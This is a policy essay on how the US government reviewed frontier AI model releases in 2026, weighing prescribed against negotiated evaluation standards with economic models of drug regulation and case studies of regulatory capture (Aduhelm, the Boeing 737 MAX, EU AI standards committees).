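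OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a preview with about 20 partners, a number reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). It is unclear how much control the government had over the list. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that officials saw the names. But *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

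GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not reach the "Critical" level for cyber attack under OpenAI's own framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't assemble a complete working attack by itself.

The government seems to have had a lower bar. After the Fable 5 shutdown, an unnamed official told Axios that any model at "Mythos level" or above would need to go through the administration. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, on one hacking benchmark, so it may well have qualified. But developers can't test a model against a phrase like "Mythos level".

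CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to companies. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

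OpenAI accepted the arrangement but argued that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

### The framework and GPT-6 Astra

On 3 August a White House official said the administration had finalised the tests, but didn't immediately explain what they measured or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day, representatives of more than ten companies visited the White House to go through the framework, which the administration has kept from the public.

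The framework may have been less final than the official suggested. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details. Lutnick, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, were leading the work together, and the White House had not put any single official in charge.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the administration had decided to exempt open models, whose parameters anyone can download. The executive order does not distinguish between open and closed models. The exemption spares developers of cheaper models a burden, but it is hard to defend on security grounds if open models become good enough at hacking. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, whereas a developer can't recall parameters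 that people have already downloaded.

The clearest example of a release since then is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cyber attack and released on 3 September. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed it, and said of the voluntary process, "But we of course did it", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations, planned to offer it to paying customers within days, and kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

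OpenAI rated Astra more dangerous than GPT-5.6 but planned a shorter preview for it. This suggests that the review had become more routine, although the government may have had Astra for weeks before anyone else outside OpenAI did. Altman called the process productive, but he had good reason to stay on good terms with the officials who would review his next model. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covers.

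### Prescribed test, negotiated release

The American review combines prescribed and negotiated standards. Its capability test counts as prescribed because the government sets it in advance for a whole class of models, although the content is secret. The public release terms for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were negotiated separately for each model.

| | Capability test | Terms of release for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 |
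|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | Federal agencies; the NSA director determines the threshold | Officials and the developer |
| When does it become final? | In August 2026, for later models | During talks about a finished model |
| How many products does it cover? | Every closed model that a developer submits | One company's models |
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody has to submit a model | The developer, through its promises |
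| Who can read it? | Officials, and developers as far as officials allow | Mainly the two parties |

The terms of release don't amount to a negotiated standard like a special protocol agreement, because the talks came too late. Anthropic's model was already on sale when the talks began, and OpenAI had already shown officials what GPT-5.6 could do, so in both cases the two sides were mostly negotiating the outcome of the review.

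A finished capability test wouldn't have prevented the dispute over Fable 5. The order calls for a benchmark of a model's hacking abilities, and since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share those abilities, the benchmark could put both above the threshold. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough, and the order sets no test for safeguards.

### Is this licensing in practice?

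In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. He argues that the government decides what requirements a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that developers treat requests as orders because they saw what happened to Anthropic. He also warns that a president could use this power to favour friendly companies.

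Conner calls the June directive a stark contradiction of the executive order. It did contradict the order in spirit, but the order's disclaimer covers only section 3, and the Commerce Department acted under export law. The White House official who disputed the "green light" also misread the disclaimer, citing the order as a bar on any mandatory federal licensing. The June directive was itself a licensing requirement, although formally for exports.

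The companies' actions are better evidence of how review works than what the order permits. OpenAI said it accepted the limited preview as "the strongest path to broader availability", which makes little sense unless it thought the government could otherwise obstruct that. Lutnick wrote, in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World, that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". When Anthropic refused a request to withdraw a model, it received an export ban the same day.

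Conner's argument is weaker on whether a developer must submit to review before release. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch, so it wasn't punished for skipping the review. Its case shows that officials can pull a model, and OpenAI's shows that fear of this can be enough to delay one. It is still unknown what would happen to a company that quietly declined the review and released a model anyway.

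The government's power to stop a release may also be less secure than it looked in June. A court could rule that chatbot access isn't an export. A developer that could verify its users' nationality might obey a similar directive while still serving American citizens, so such a directive wouldn't always take a model off the market.

Even so, "licensing in practice" describes the position of the leading closed-model developers better than "voluntary" does. But they lack the protection that a good licensing system gives applicants. When the FDA withdraws from a special protocol agreement, the drug company receives written reasons and has a right of appeal. Anthropic had no equivalent, and Fable 5 stayed on the market for three days.

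## When does it pay to fix the standard in advance?

US officials settled the release of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 one model at a time. In September and October 2026 alone, 133 AI services in China completed a filing built around one published test. The better approach depends partly on how many products need review and how long a test stays useful.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed this choice for laws in general. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before anyone acts. What Kaplow calls a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets its content afterwards, when a court judges what a particular driver did. A rule takes more effort to write, because lawmakers have to work out the right answer in advance, but less effort to use, because drivers don't have to guess what a court will think and courts don't have to work out the answer again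 in every case. The extra effort of writing a rule is therefore worthwhile when many similar cases come up.

A negotiated evaluation standard falls between a rule and a standard in Kaplow's sense. It exists before the developer gathers the evidence, as a rule would, but the regulator must repeat much of the work for the next product. Kaplow's point about costs therefore applies to the choice between negotiating and prescribing. He also argues that people follow a law more closely when they can cheaply find out beforehand what it requires. This is mainly an argument against announcing no standard at all.

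### How many reviews does a protocol need?

Suppose a regulator spends $20 million writing a protocol for testing whether AI models can carry out cyber attacks. The protocol saves $0.5 million per review because reviewers don't have to design a test from scratch, so it pays for itself after 40 reviews. But the regulator reviews only 12 models a year, and new capabilities make the protocol obsolete after two years. Over those two years, it saves $12 million across 24 reviews, so negotiating each test would have been $8 million cheaper.

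At 12 reviews a year, the protocol would have to last three years and four months to reach the 40 reviews it needs to break even. At the pace of China's filings that autumn, a regulator would reach 40 in less than three weeks.

Obsolescence matters less if the regulator can reuse old work. For example, if it can update the protocol for $5 million every two years, it is $8 million behind after two years, $1 million behind after four, and $6 million ahead after six.

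These sums leave out mistakes. Kaplow notes that rules can cover too much or too little, and a fixed test will suit some products badly. If it leads to one more wrong approval in every 50 reviews than a tailored test would, and each such mistake costs the public $25 million, the average loss is $0.5 million per review, which cancels the whole saving. Negotiated tests could also lead to more mistakes than a fixed one, since officials negotiating in a hurry can agree to a bad test.

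### Gambling on a worthless product

The evaluation standard also affects which products companies submit. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) models a company that knows whether its drug works and a regulator that doesn't. The company pays C to run a trial and earns R if the regulator approves the drug. A worthless drug still has a probability α of passing by luck, so submitting one earns αR − C on average, and the company has a reason to do so whenever αR is greater than C.

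Suppose the trial costs $50 million and 5% of worthless drugs pass. The trial deters companies from gambling on worthless drugs only if approval is worth $1 billion or less. If approval is worth $1.5 billion, a worthless drug earns 5% of that on average, or $75 million, for a gain of $25 million after the cost of the trial. The company will lose its $50 million 19 times out of 20, but one with many failed drugs could profit by testing them all.

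In an example from Bates and colleagues, a trial costs $10 million and passes 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, companies test only their effective drugs, so every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, they test the ineffective ones too. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the drugs that pass the same trial would then be ineffective.

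Bates and colleagues apply this reasoning to three simplified versions of what the FDA requires, with total trial costs of $50 million. The break-even values follow from their figures.

| Evidence required | Chance that a worthless drug passes | Value of approval at which gambling breaks even | Average result of gambling on a $10 billion drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion | Loses $44 million |
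| One trial with a stronger result | 0.5% | $10 billion | Breaks even |
| At least one success in two trials | 4.94% | About $1 billion | Gains $444 million |

The last version is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but Bates and colleagues cite aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the agency approved after only one of two trials succeeded.

Companies are probably less tempted to gamble on useless drugs than the table suggests. Bates and colleagues assumed a low trial cost because a gambler would prefer a small, cheap trial, but some estimates of the average cost are close to $300 million. They acknowledge that a company caught testing a drug it believed to be useless could face lawsuits and lose its reputation, and that insurers might not pay much for a drug with marginal evidence. Companies also seldom know for certain that a drug doesn't work. Tetenov, whom they cite, concluded in an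 earlier analysis that even a 15% chance of passing wouldn't make gambling worthwhile for an average drug. The danger is greatest for unusually profitable products.

### A menu instead of one pass mark

A single pass mark works poorly when products differ greatly in value. If a trial costs $50 million, a 5% chance of passing by luck is enough to make it profitable to test a product that doesn't work but would be worth $10 billion if approved. If the product would be worth only $250 million, the regulator could accept a 20% chance without creating that incentive, so 5% is stricter than necessary. But to adjust the pass mark this way, the regulator must know what each product is worth, and it often doesn't.

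Bates and colleagues would let the company choose from a menu of contracts. Each contract states how much profit the company may make for each possible trial result. The regulator accepts any contract under which a worthless product would earn, on average, no more than the trial costs. For a $50 million trial, the menu could include these:

- up to $250 million for a result that a worthless product has a 20% chance of reaching
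- up to $1 billion for a result it has a 5% chance of reaching
- up to $10 billion for a result it has a 0.5% chance of reaching
- up to $500 million for the 5% result, and another $5 billion for the 0.5% result.

A company with a worthless product would earn $50 million on average from any of these options, so it would gain nothing after paying for the trial. A company with a good product that could earn $10 billion would probably accept the 0.5% limit, because its product has a decent chance of meeting it. The regulator doesn't have to find out what the product is worth, because the company uses what it knows about the product when it chooses.

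Dividing the permitted profit by the cost of the trial gives an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the product is worthless. The $1 billion contract, for example, pays either 20 times the cost of the trial or nothing. Bates and colleagues prove that menus built this way, and only those, give the regulator the best worst-case protection when it doesn't know how many applicants have worthless products.

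The menu combines prescription and negotiation. The regulator fixes one condition for everyone in advance, each company proposes its own test, and the regulator checks that the test meets the condition. This resembles special protocol assessment, except that FDA reviewers have no formula for checking proposals and the agency doesn't cap profits. The cap is awkward, but it need not reduce the profit from good products much, because e-values usually grow exponentially with the number of patients, so a large enough trial soon justifies the full profit. An AI regulator could instead limit a model's number of customers or its permitted uses, but that would control the developer's profit only roughly.

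Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend the idea to evidence that arrives in stages, where a company can keep checking the results and stop when they happen to look good. They use a running measure of evidence that, for a worthless product, has at most a 1-in-10 chance of ever reaching 10 and at most a 1-in-100 chance of ever reaching 100. If taking part costs $50 million, the regulator could allow $250 million of profit at level 10 and another $2.5 billion at level 100. A worthless product would then earn at most $25 million on average from each reward. Together these only cover the cost of taking part, so the company can't expect to make money on a worthless product, whenever it decides to stop.

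This version suits AI models that developers release to a few partners before the public. If the company reports every sample, it could also help with a test like China's, which a company can repeat on new samples until its chatbot passes. Chugg and colleagues mention one existing application to AI, by Velasevic and colleagues, who design contracts that protect customers from a provider secretly switching them to a worse model.

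### Can the regulator keep its word?

All of this assumes the regulator will honour the contract. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) compares regulators that can commit to a standard with regulators that can't. In its analysis, the company pays for research, everyone sees the results, and each result raises or lowers the probability that the product is good. The company wants approval whether or not the product is good, and it gives up when the probability falls so low that more research isn't worth the money.

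Suppose that approving a bad product does four times as much harm as approving a good one does good. If the regulator had to decide immediately, it would approve at any probability above 80%. What happens next depends on the rules:

- If the company can ask for approval only once, and the regulator must answer yes or no, the company stops its research as soon as the probability reaches 80%. Henry and Ottaviani compare this to the early days of American drug regulation, when doctors could only accept or reject a drug on the evidence they had.
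- If the regulator can always ask for more research, it will hold out for more than 80%, because it benefits from the research without paying for it. The company foresees this and gives up sooner when results are poor. This resembles the system after 1938.
- If the regulator can commit to a threshold before the research starts, it will choose one above 80% but below what it would otherwise hold out for. The FDA gained this kind of power in 1962.

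Both the regulator and the company do better when the regulator commits to a threshold in advance than when it can keep demanding more research. Lowering the threshold slightly does the regulator little harm, because the threshold was already close to the level it prefers. But the lower threshold leads the company to continue with some products it would have abandoned, and a few of those turn out to be good.

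The regulator's commitment has to be binding, because once the company reaches the agreed threshold, the regulator would rather ask for more. A company that expects this will act as if the regulator had promised nothing. This is a good argument for the legal protection in a special protocol agreement, and against the extra demands that Chinese provincial offices reportedly add to the published test.

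A regulator can commit to either a prescribed or a negotiated standard, so Henry and Ottaviani's result doesn't favour prescribed ones. If anything, it slightly favours negotiation, because the best threshold is higher for products that look more promising at the start, whose developers need less encouragement to continue. A single threshold will therefore be wrong for some products.

Two of their other findings limit the case for a lenient commitment. When research is expensive enough, or delay costly enough, society does better if the company can ask for approval just once, as in the early days. A regulator that considers only patients sets the threshold too high, and companies abandon too many good products. Society's welfare here includes the company's profits and research costs.

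The other finding applies when the regulator takes those research costs into account. If approval is very profitable, companies will spend too much on testing unpromising products. The regulator should then commit to a stricter threshold than it would apply without a commitment, and for the least promising products it should set the threshold high enough to stop the research. Bates and colleagues also recommend more demanding tests for very profitable products, but their reason is to deter companies that know their products don't work.

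### A standard that changes with the results

A regulator can also commit in advance to a threshold that changes with the results. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) works out the best plan of this kind. The threshold stays fixed until the results are so disappointing that the company is about to quit. The regulator then lowers it just enough to keep the company going, and never raises it again. If the results get bad enough, the regulator lets the company quit.

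The drawback is that wrong approvals become more common among products that take longer to test. McClellan's real-world example is Alzheimer's disease. After many drugs had failed, the FDA proposed in 2018 to drop one of the criteria for a successful trial, which encouraged companies to keep trying.

If the company knows more about its product than the regulator does, the regulator may do best to offer a fast track, on which the threshold starts low but jumps if the results fall to a set level. A company with private doubts about its product is more likely to face the higher threshold, so it has a reason to choose the ordinary route. For drugs that go on sale before their final tests, Lopomo, Ridley and colleagues (2024) find in *Optimal Conditional Drug Approval* that it may be best to limit early sales to a share of patients and commit to a lower threshold for final approval.

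A regulator can therefore fix a standard in advance without making it rigid. But lowering the threshold after bad results makes sense only when the regulator's main worry is losing a useful product. If a test suggests that an AI model can help people make weapons, the regulator has no reason to make the next test easier.

### Few applicants and short-lived tests

Economists developed most of these arguments with drugs in mind, but frontier AI has far fewer applicants. Only twelve companies had frontier safety frameworks at the end of 2025. Each may release several models a year, but a regulator could still wait a long time for 40 comparable reviews. A prescribed test is much easier to justify for consumer chatbots because there are so many of them.

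Having few cases to review may also make the regulator's promises less credible. McClellan argues that the FDA can keep a commitment because it reviews so many drugs, and breaking its word on one would damage its dealings over later ones. A frontier AI regulator would have fewer future cases at stake, but it would deal with the same developers every few months, and they would remember a broken promise.

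Fast obsolescence is a strong argument against prescribing an entire protocol, but some parts last longer than others. Test questions about hacking may be too easy within a year, while rules on who marks the answers or how to report failed attempts could last for many years. In the invented example, suppose these durable rules account for $5 million of the protocol's cost and $0.2 million of the saving per review. They pay for themselves after 25 reviews, or just over two years. The remaining parts cost $15 million and save $0.3 million per review, so they take 50 reviews, or more than four years, to pay for themselves. The regulator should prescribe the durable rules and negotiate the rest.

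### Cheap and hidden tests

Testing an AI model generally costs much less than a large drug trial, so developers have more reason to gamble on a bad model passing. If a test costs $5 million and a release is worth $5 billion, a developer that cares only about profit would submit a model it knew to be dangerous if the model had more than a 0.1% chance of passing. A regulator could discourage this by charging a large fee or imposing a long wait after a failure. McClellan finds that higher testing costs can help a regulator when the company has private information, because a company with doubts about its product is less willing to pay them.

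α is also much harder to estimate for AI. In a drug trial, the statistical design determines the chance that a worthless drug passes, and the regulator can reduce it by requiring a stronger result. A dangerous AI model may pass because the testers never found the prompt that would expose the danger, and nobody knows how likely that is. Asking many more questions of the same kind may not help.

Hidden testing undermines the models in another way. Henry and Ottaviani assume that everyone sees the results as they come in. They add that private results would lead to the same outcome if the company could prove what it had found and the regulator could see how long the research had lasted. Drug trials are hard to hide, but an AI developer could run a test many times overnight and report one result. If each run had an independent 5% chance of a false pass, 14 runs would give the developer a better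 than even chance of at least one. Registering each run beforehand or having an outsider run the test would help.

### When other people bear the harm

Bates and colleagues' condition stops companies from profiting, on average, by submitting products they know should fail, but it doesn't limit the harm to anyone else. Suppose a release is worth $1 billion to the developer, while a dangerous model would do $20 billion of damage to people who never bought or used it. If the test costs $50 million and has a 5% chance of a false pass, the developer gains nothing on average by knowingly submitting a dangerous model. But a developer that doesn't know its model is dangerous will still submit it, and each submission costs other people $1 billion on average. Reducing that to $50 million would require a false-pass rate of 0.25%.

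Harm to outsiders also weakens the case for letting the company ask only once when research is expensive, because Henry and Ottaviani count only the gains and losses of the company and its customers. Their argument for a lenient commitment is weak here too. Leniency is meant to stop companies from abandoning research too early, but a developer that has already spent heavily on training a model is unlikely to give up because of a few more weeks of testing. For dangerous capabilities, a regulator should therefore commit to a strict threshold before testing starts, whether it negotiates the test or prescribes it.

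How strict the standard needs to be depends partly on whether the regulator can reverse an approval. Henry and Ottaviani treat approval as final. This is nearly true of an open model, which its developer can't recall. A regulator can take somewhat more risk with a closed model if someone would notice the harm in time.

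## Does negotiating the evidence let developers capture the regulator?

A strict standard does little good if the officials who apply it have come to favour the developer. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions shift toward the interests of the firms it regulates and away from the public's. It is an obvious concern with negotiated standards, because officials and a company must work together, often in private, on a single product that may be worth billions.

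### How a company could gain influence

Negotiation gives a company several openings:

- **Information.** The company built the product and ran the tests. Officials who rely on it for the data, and for an explanation of the data, may come to see the product as the company does.
- **Private contact.** Officials who meet a company every week hear its arguments far more often than those of patients or rival experts, who aren't in the room.
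- **Careers.** An official who hopes to work in the industry has a reason to avoid making enemies there. In frontier AI, a handful of developers employ many of the people a regulator would want to hire.
- **A shared plan.** Officials who helped design a test have a stake in it. If the test turns out to be a poor one, they have to admit their own mistake as well as the company's.

People have long worried about regulatory capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new federal railroad commission. The older such a body gets, he wrote, the more inclined it will be to "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that Olney was only making a prediction and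 had an interest in the matter.

The openings that negotiation gives developers don't always lead to capture either. The FDA agreed with Amarin on a plan for the ANCHOR trial, then abandoned the agreement when new studies cast doubt on the trial's endpoint.

### What would count as proof?

Carpenter and Moss think that people allege capture far too easily. They would ask anyone who alleges it to do three things:

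1. Say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that someone could show the claim to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's.
3. Show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A decision that benefits a company doesn't prove capture, since officials can help a company by mistake or because the public interest coincides with the company's. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder case. A son who argued bitterly with his father a few days before the father's murder is a reasonable suspect, but no court should convict him because of the argument. They treat the revolving door between government and industry in the same way, as evidence that makes capture plausible but doesn't prove it. For example, one American telecommunications commissioner cast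 pivotal votes in favour of the industry and left about a year later for a senior job at a company the agency regulated.

Hardly any case passes this test. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, calls the definition exceptionally demanding and notes that even Carpenter and Moss's best example, the board that once regulated American airlines, is open to dispute. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss some real capture. The third requirement is especially hard to meet when officials and companies keep poor records of their dealings, so a regulator could avoid a finding of capture partly through careless record-keeping.

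Capture is also a matter of degree. Suppose an independent regulator would prevent ten serious accidents a year, and industry pressure reduces that to seven. Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture, because the public is still better off with the regulator than without it. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a new agency. Weak capture is therefore a reason to repair a system of negotiated standards, and there is reason to scrap it only if capture is strong.

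### Biogen, the FDA and Aduhelm

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped its two large trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, later sold as Aduhelm, because an independent analysis indicated they were unlikely to succeed. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021. Staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees then spent 18 months investigating the approval and published their findings in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022).

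At a conference in Philadelphia two months after the trials stopped, Biogen's head of research described new findings from them to Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office. Dunn suggested a formal meeting, where the two sides agreed to analyse the data together in a working group.

Between July 2019 and July 2020, the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, or more than two a week. The full number is unknown, and the investigators found no official record of at least 66 of the calls and exchanges other than the emails scheduling them. According to one FDA reviewer, Biogen kept the records of the working group's meetings and emailed them to the agency.

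In September 2019 an FDA statistician concluded that Biogen had not provided substantial evidence that the drug worked. The agency's statisticians took part in the working group for a time, but were no longer invited after they raised concerns about the analyses.

Before a difficult approval decision, the FDA often consults a committee of outside experts. The agency and the company usually write separate briefing papers for the committee. For Aduhelm, the FDA and Biogen wrote a joint one, which the FDA had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Biogen therefore saw drafts of the FDA's responses to its arguments. At one point, FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and put it in the company's section. The statisticians had two or three days to comment on a draft.

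None of the committee's 11 members recommended approval when they met in November 2020. An internal council of FDA experts also reacted unfavourably the following April. Within three weeks, the FDA told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval instead. This would rely on a reduction in amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, as a stand-in for a benefit to patients.

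Dunn had told the committee of outside experts in November that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". The agency had also stated in its published guidance that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for such a measure. The FDA didn't ask the committee about the new basis for approval. The agency's head of biostatistics dissented, and three committee members resigned in protest.

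### Was it capture?

The FDA reviewed its own conduct in spring 2021 and found no evidence that its dealings with Biogen before the application were "anything but appropriate", given how badly patients needed a treatment. But it concluded that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" and that a joint briefing paper was the wrong choice when its own staff disagreed.

The FDA told the investigators that it had relied on data from three amyloid drugs, including data that weren't available when the outside experts met. Lecanemab, another of the three, later slowed patients' decline in a large trial reported in September 2022, but two trials of a different amyloid drug, Roche's gantenerumab, failed that November.

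It is fairly easy to argue that this case meets the first two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test. On the first, American law defines the public interest here by requiring evidence that a drug works or is reasonably likely to. On the second, the FDA departed from its own guidance in a way that favoured Biogen, after two groups of experts had judged the evidence unfavourably.

It is harder to show that Biogen caused the departure. The company had a motive, since it estimated that Aduhelm could bring in $18 billion a year at its peak, and it planned a "high-touch engagement strategy with regulators". But much of the initiative came from officials. Dunn suggested the first formal meeting and thought one of the trials might be "a home run". FDA staff also encouraged Biogen to seek approval for everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had included only people in the early stages. Some of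 Biogen's own staff worried that this would damage the company's credibility, but Biogen didn't object.

The officials' eagerness for a treatment for a terrible disease seems to explain this at least as well as company control does. The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Requiring sceptical reviewers to attend every meeting might temper that eagerness, but banning officials from leaving for industry jobs would not.

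Aduhelm is weaker evidence against agreements made before a trial, such as those under special protocol assessment. The working group began after the trials had stopped, so both sides knew the results and were looking for a convincing way to interpret them. If they had agreed in advance how to treat one successful trial and one failed one, they would have had much less to discuss in those 115 contacts.

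### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed Boeing's engineering and management, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it attributed to regulatory capture.

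The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of an airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. Boeing employees called authorized representatives checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee found several cases in which these employees didn't pass on important safety information. In 2016, one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly but didn't tell the FAA.

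The safety case also depended on the poor assumption that pilots would respond to the fault within four seconds. The House investigators describe a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't share that result with the FAA.

Agreement with the regulator contributed to the MCAS failure because the FAA had agreed to let Boeing employees do much of the checking, and it accepted what Boeing told it about the software. The FAA had not negotiated easier safety rules for MCAS. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in the process led the FAA to misunderstand the software. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group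 responsible for pilot training. That group left MCAS out of its report, so it was also missing from airlines' manuals and training materials.

The House investigators argued that if an aircraft that complies with the rules can crash twice in five months, the regulatory system must be flawed. That is a good argument for changing the system, but it doesn't establish capture, because an honest regulator that misunderstood the software could also have approved the aircraft. There is clearer evidence of deliberate influence from after the crashes. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that when the FAA was testing the corrected aircraft, Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

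A prescribed test can have the same weakness as the MAX's certification if the company judges its own results. Under China's chatbot standard, developers write the questions and judge the answers, so their employees face a conflict of interest much like that of Boeing's representatives. Chinese officials also run their own tests, however.

### Who sits on Europe's AI standards committee?

Companies can also influence a prescribed standard while a committee is writing it. Chinese AI companies helped draft the national chatbot standard. In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing the technical standards for the AI Act.

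The standards bodies don't publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who described themselves online as taking part:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
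| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives came from European firms and nearly a quarter from American ones, including four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM. A multinational can join the national standards body of each European country where it has a branch, and so place people in several delegations. One anonymous participant described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

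In February 2026, the European Commission described a different mix of experts. It holds no official figures, but cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. A year earlier, it had acknowledged that industry supplied the majority.

The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' count described themselves as independent, then 89 of the 143 people, or 62%, would fall outside industry. Whether they are independent depends on who pays them, and consultants don't have to declare their clients publicly. Both counts also have limitations. People who advertise their committee work online may not be typical, and the questionnaire relied on people's own descriptions of themselves.

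The number of people a group has on a committee matters partly because someone has to write the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, told Corporate Europe Observatory that work often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a starting point, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company must change.

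Industry doesn't control the whole process, however. A small-business association leads the working group on risk management, and trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. The Commission pays several such organisations to take part in standards work. It also reviews the drafts and can refuse to give a finished standard legal effect. According to the committee's chair, global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones, but the Commission rejected an international standard as a way to meet the AI Act's quality management rules, partly because that standard treated risk differently.

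In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* found no maladministration by the Commission but suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and a colleague, Shaw, argue for a bigger change, with the Commission itself taking charge of standards that attract serious political disagreement.

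Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the membership figures show an opportunity for capture. Proving that capture occurred would require comparing successive drafts and showing that companies had weakened the protections the law requires.

A prescribed standard is probably harder for a developer to influence than a single negotiation, because competing companies, unions and national delegations can all object. But the developer gains more by succeeding, since a weak test adopted by a committee applies to every product in the class, not just one model. Rival companies also have little reason to oppose a standard that is too easy for all of them.

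### Favour and punishment

Capture theory is mainly about companies having too much power over officials. The American reviews of frontier models in 2026 also raised the opposite fear, that officials with no fixed standard can use their power to help friends and hurt enemies.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dislikes drug-style licensing of AI but considers the informal American process worse in some respects, because it lacks the public reasons and appeals that a licensing law would provide. Cato expects companies that decline the voluntary tests to face retaliation.

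The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with Cato about regulation, shares this worry. It notes that the administration had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February 2026 and was defending in court its attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". It also imagines a president abusing the new system, for instance by giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democrats.

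*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Just Security, 2026) describes a different danger, in which political favour and capture reinforce each other because companies that depend on officials' goodwill have good reason to cultivate it. AI developers are the only group the executive order mentions as helping agencies design the review framework, and the order doesn't define the "trusted partners" who receive models early. Large developers that are confident of their access to the White House may prefer this arrangement to a law that treats everyone alike, because they can help decide who becomes a partner and exclude smaller rivals.

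Claims of retaliation deserve the same scrutiny as claims of capture. Officials may have ordered Fable 5 off the market because of the earlier fight. But Amazon's report of a flaw in the model's safeguards gave them a security reason to act, and they lifted the controls within three weeks. The government also asked OpenAI to limit a release, even though OpenAI had recently agreed to supply AI for the Defense Department's classified systems. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

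Retaliation is therefore plausible but unproven, and the secrecy of the process makes the question nearly impossible to settle. If officials acted in good faith, they can't easily show it, because they never published a standard that the model had failed.

A rejected company could cite a published pass mark when disputing the decision, but it could also cite a written agreement signed before testing. This is therefore an argument for announcing some standard more than an argument for prescribing one. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, but with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a power for Congress to overturn the restrictions.

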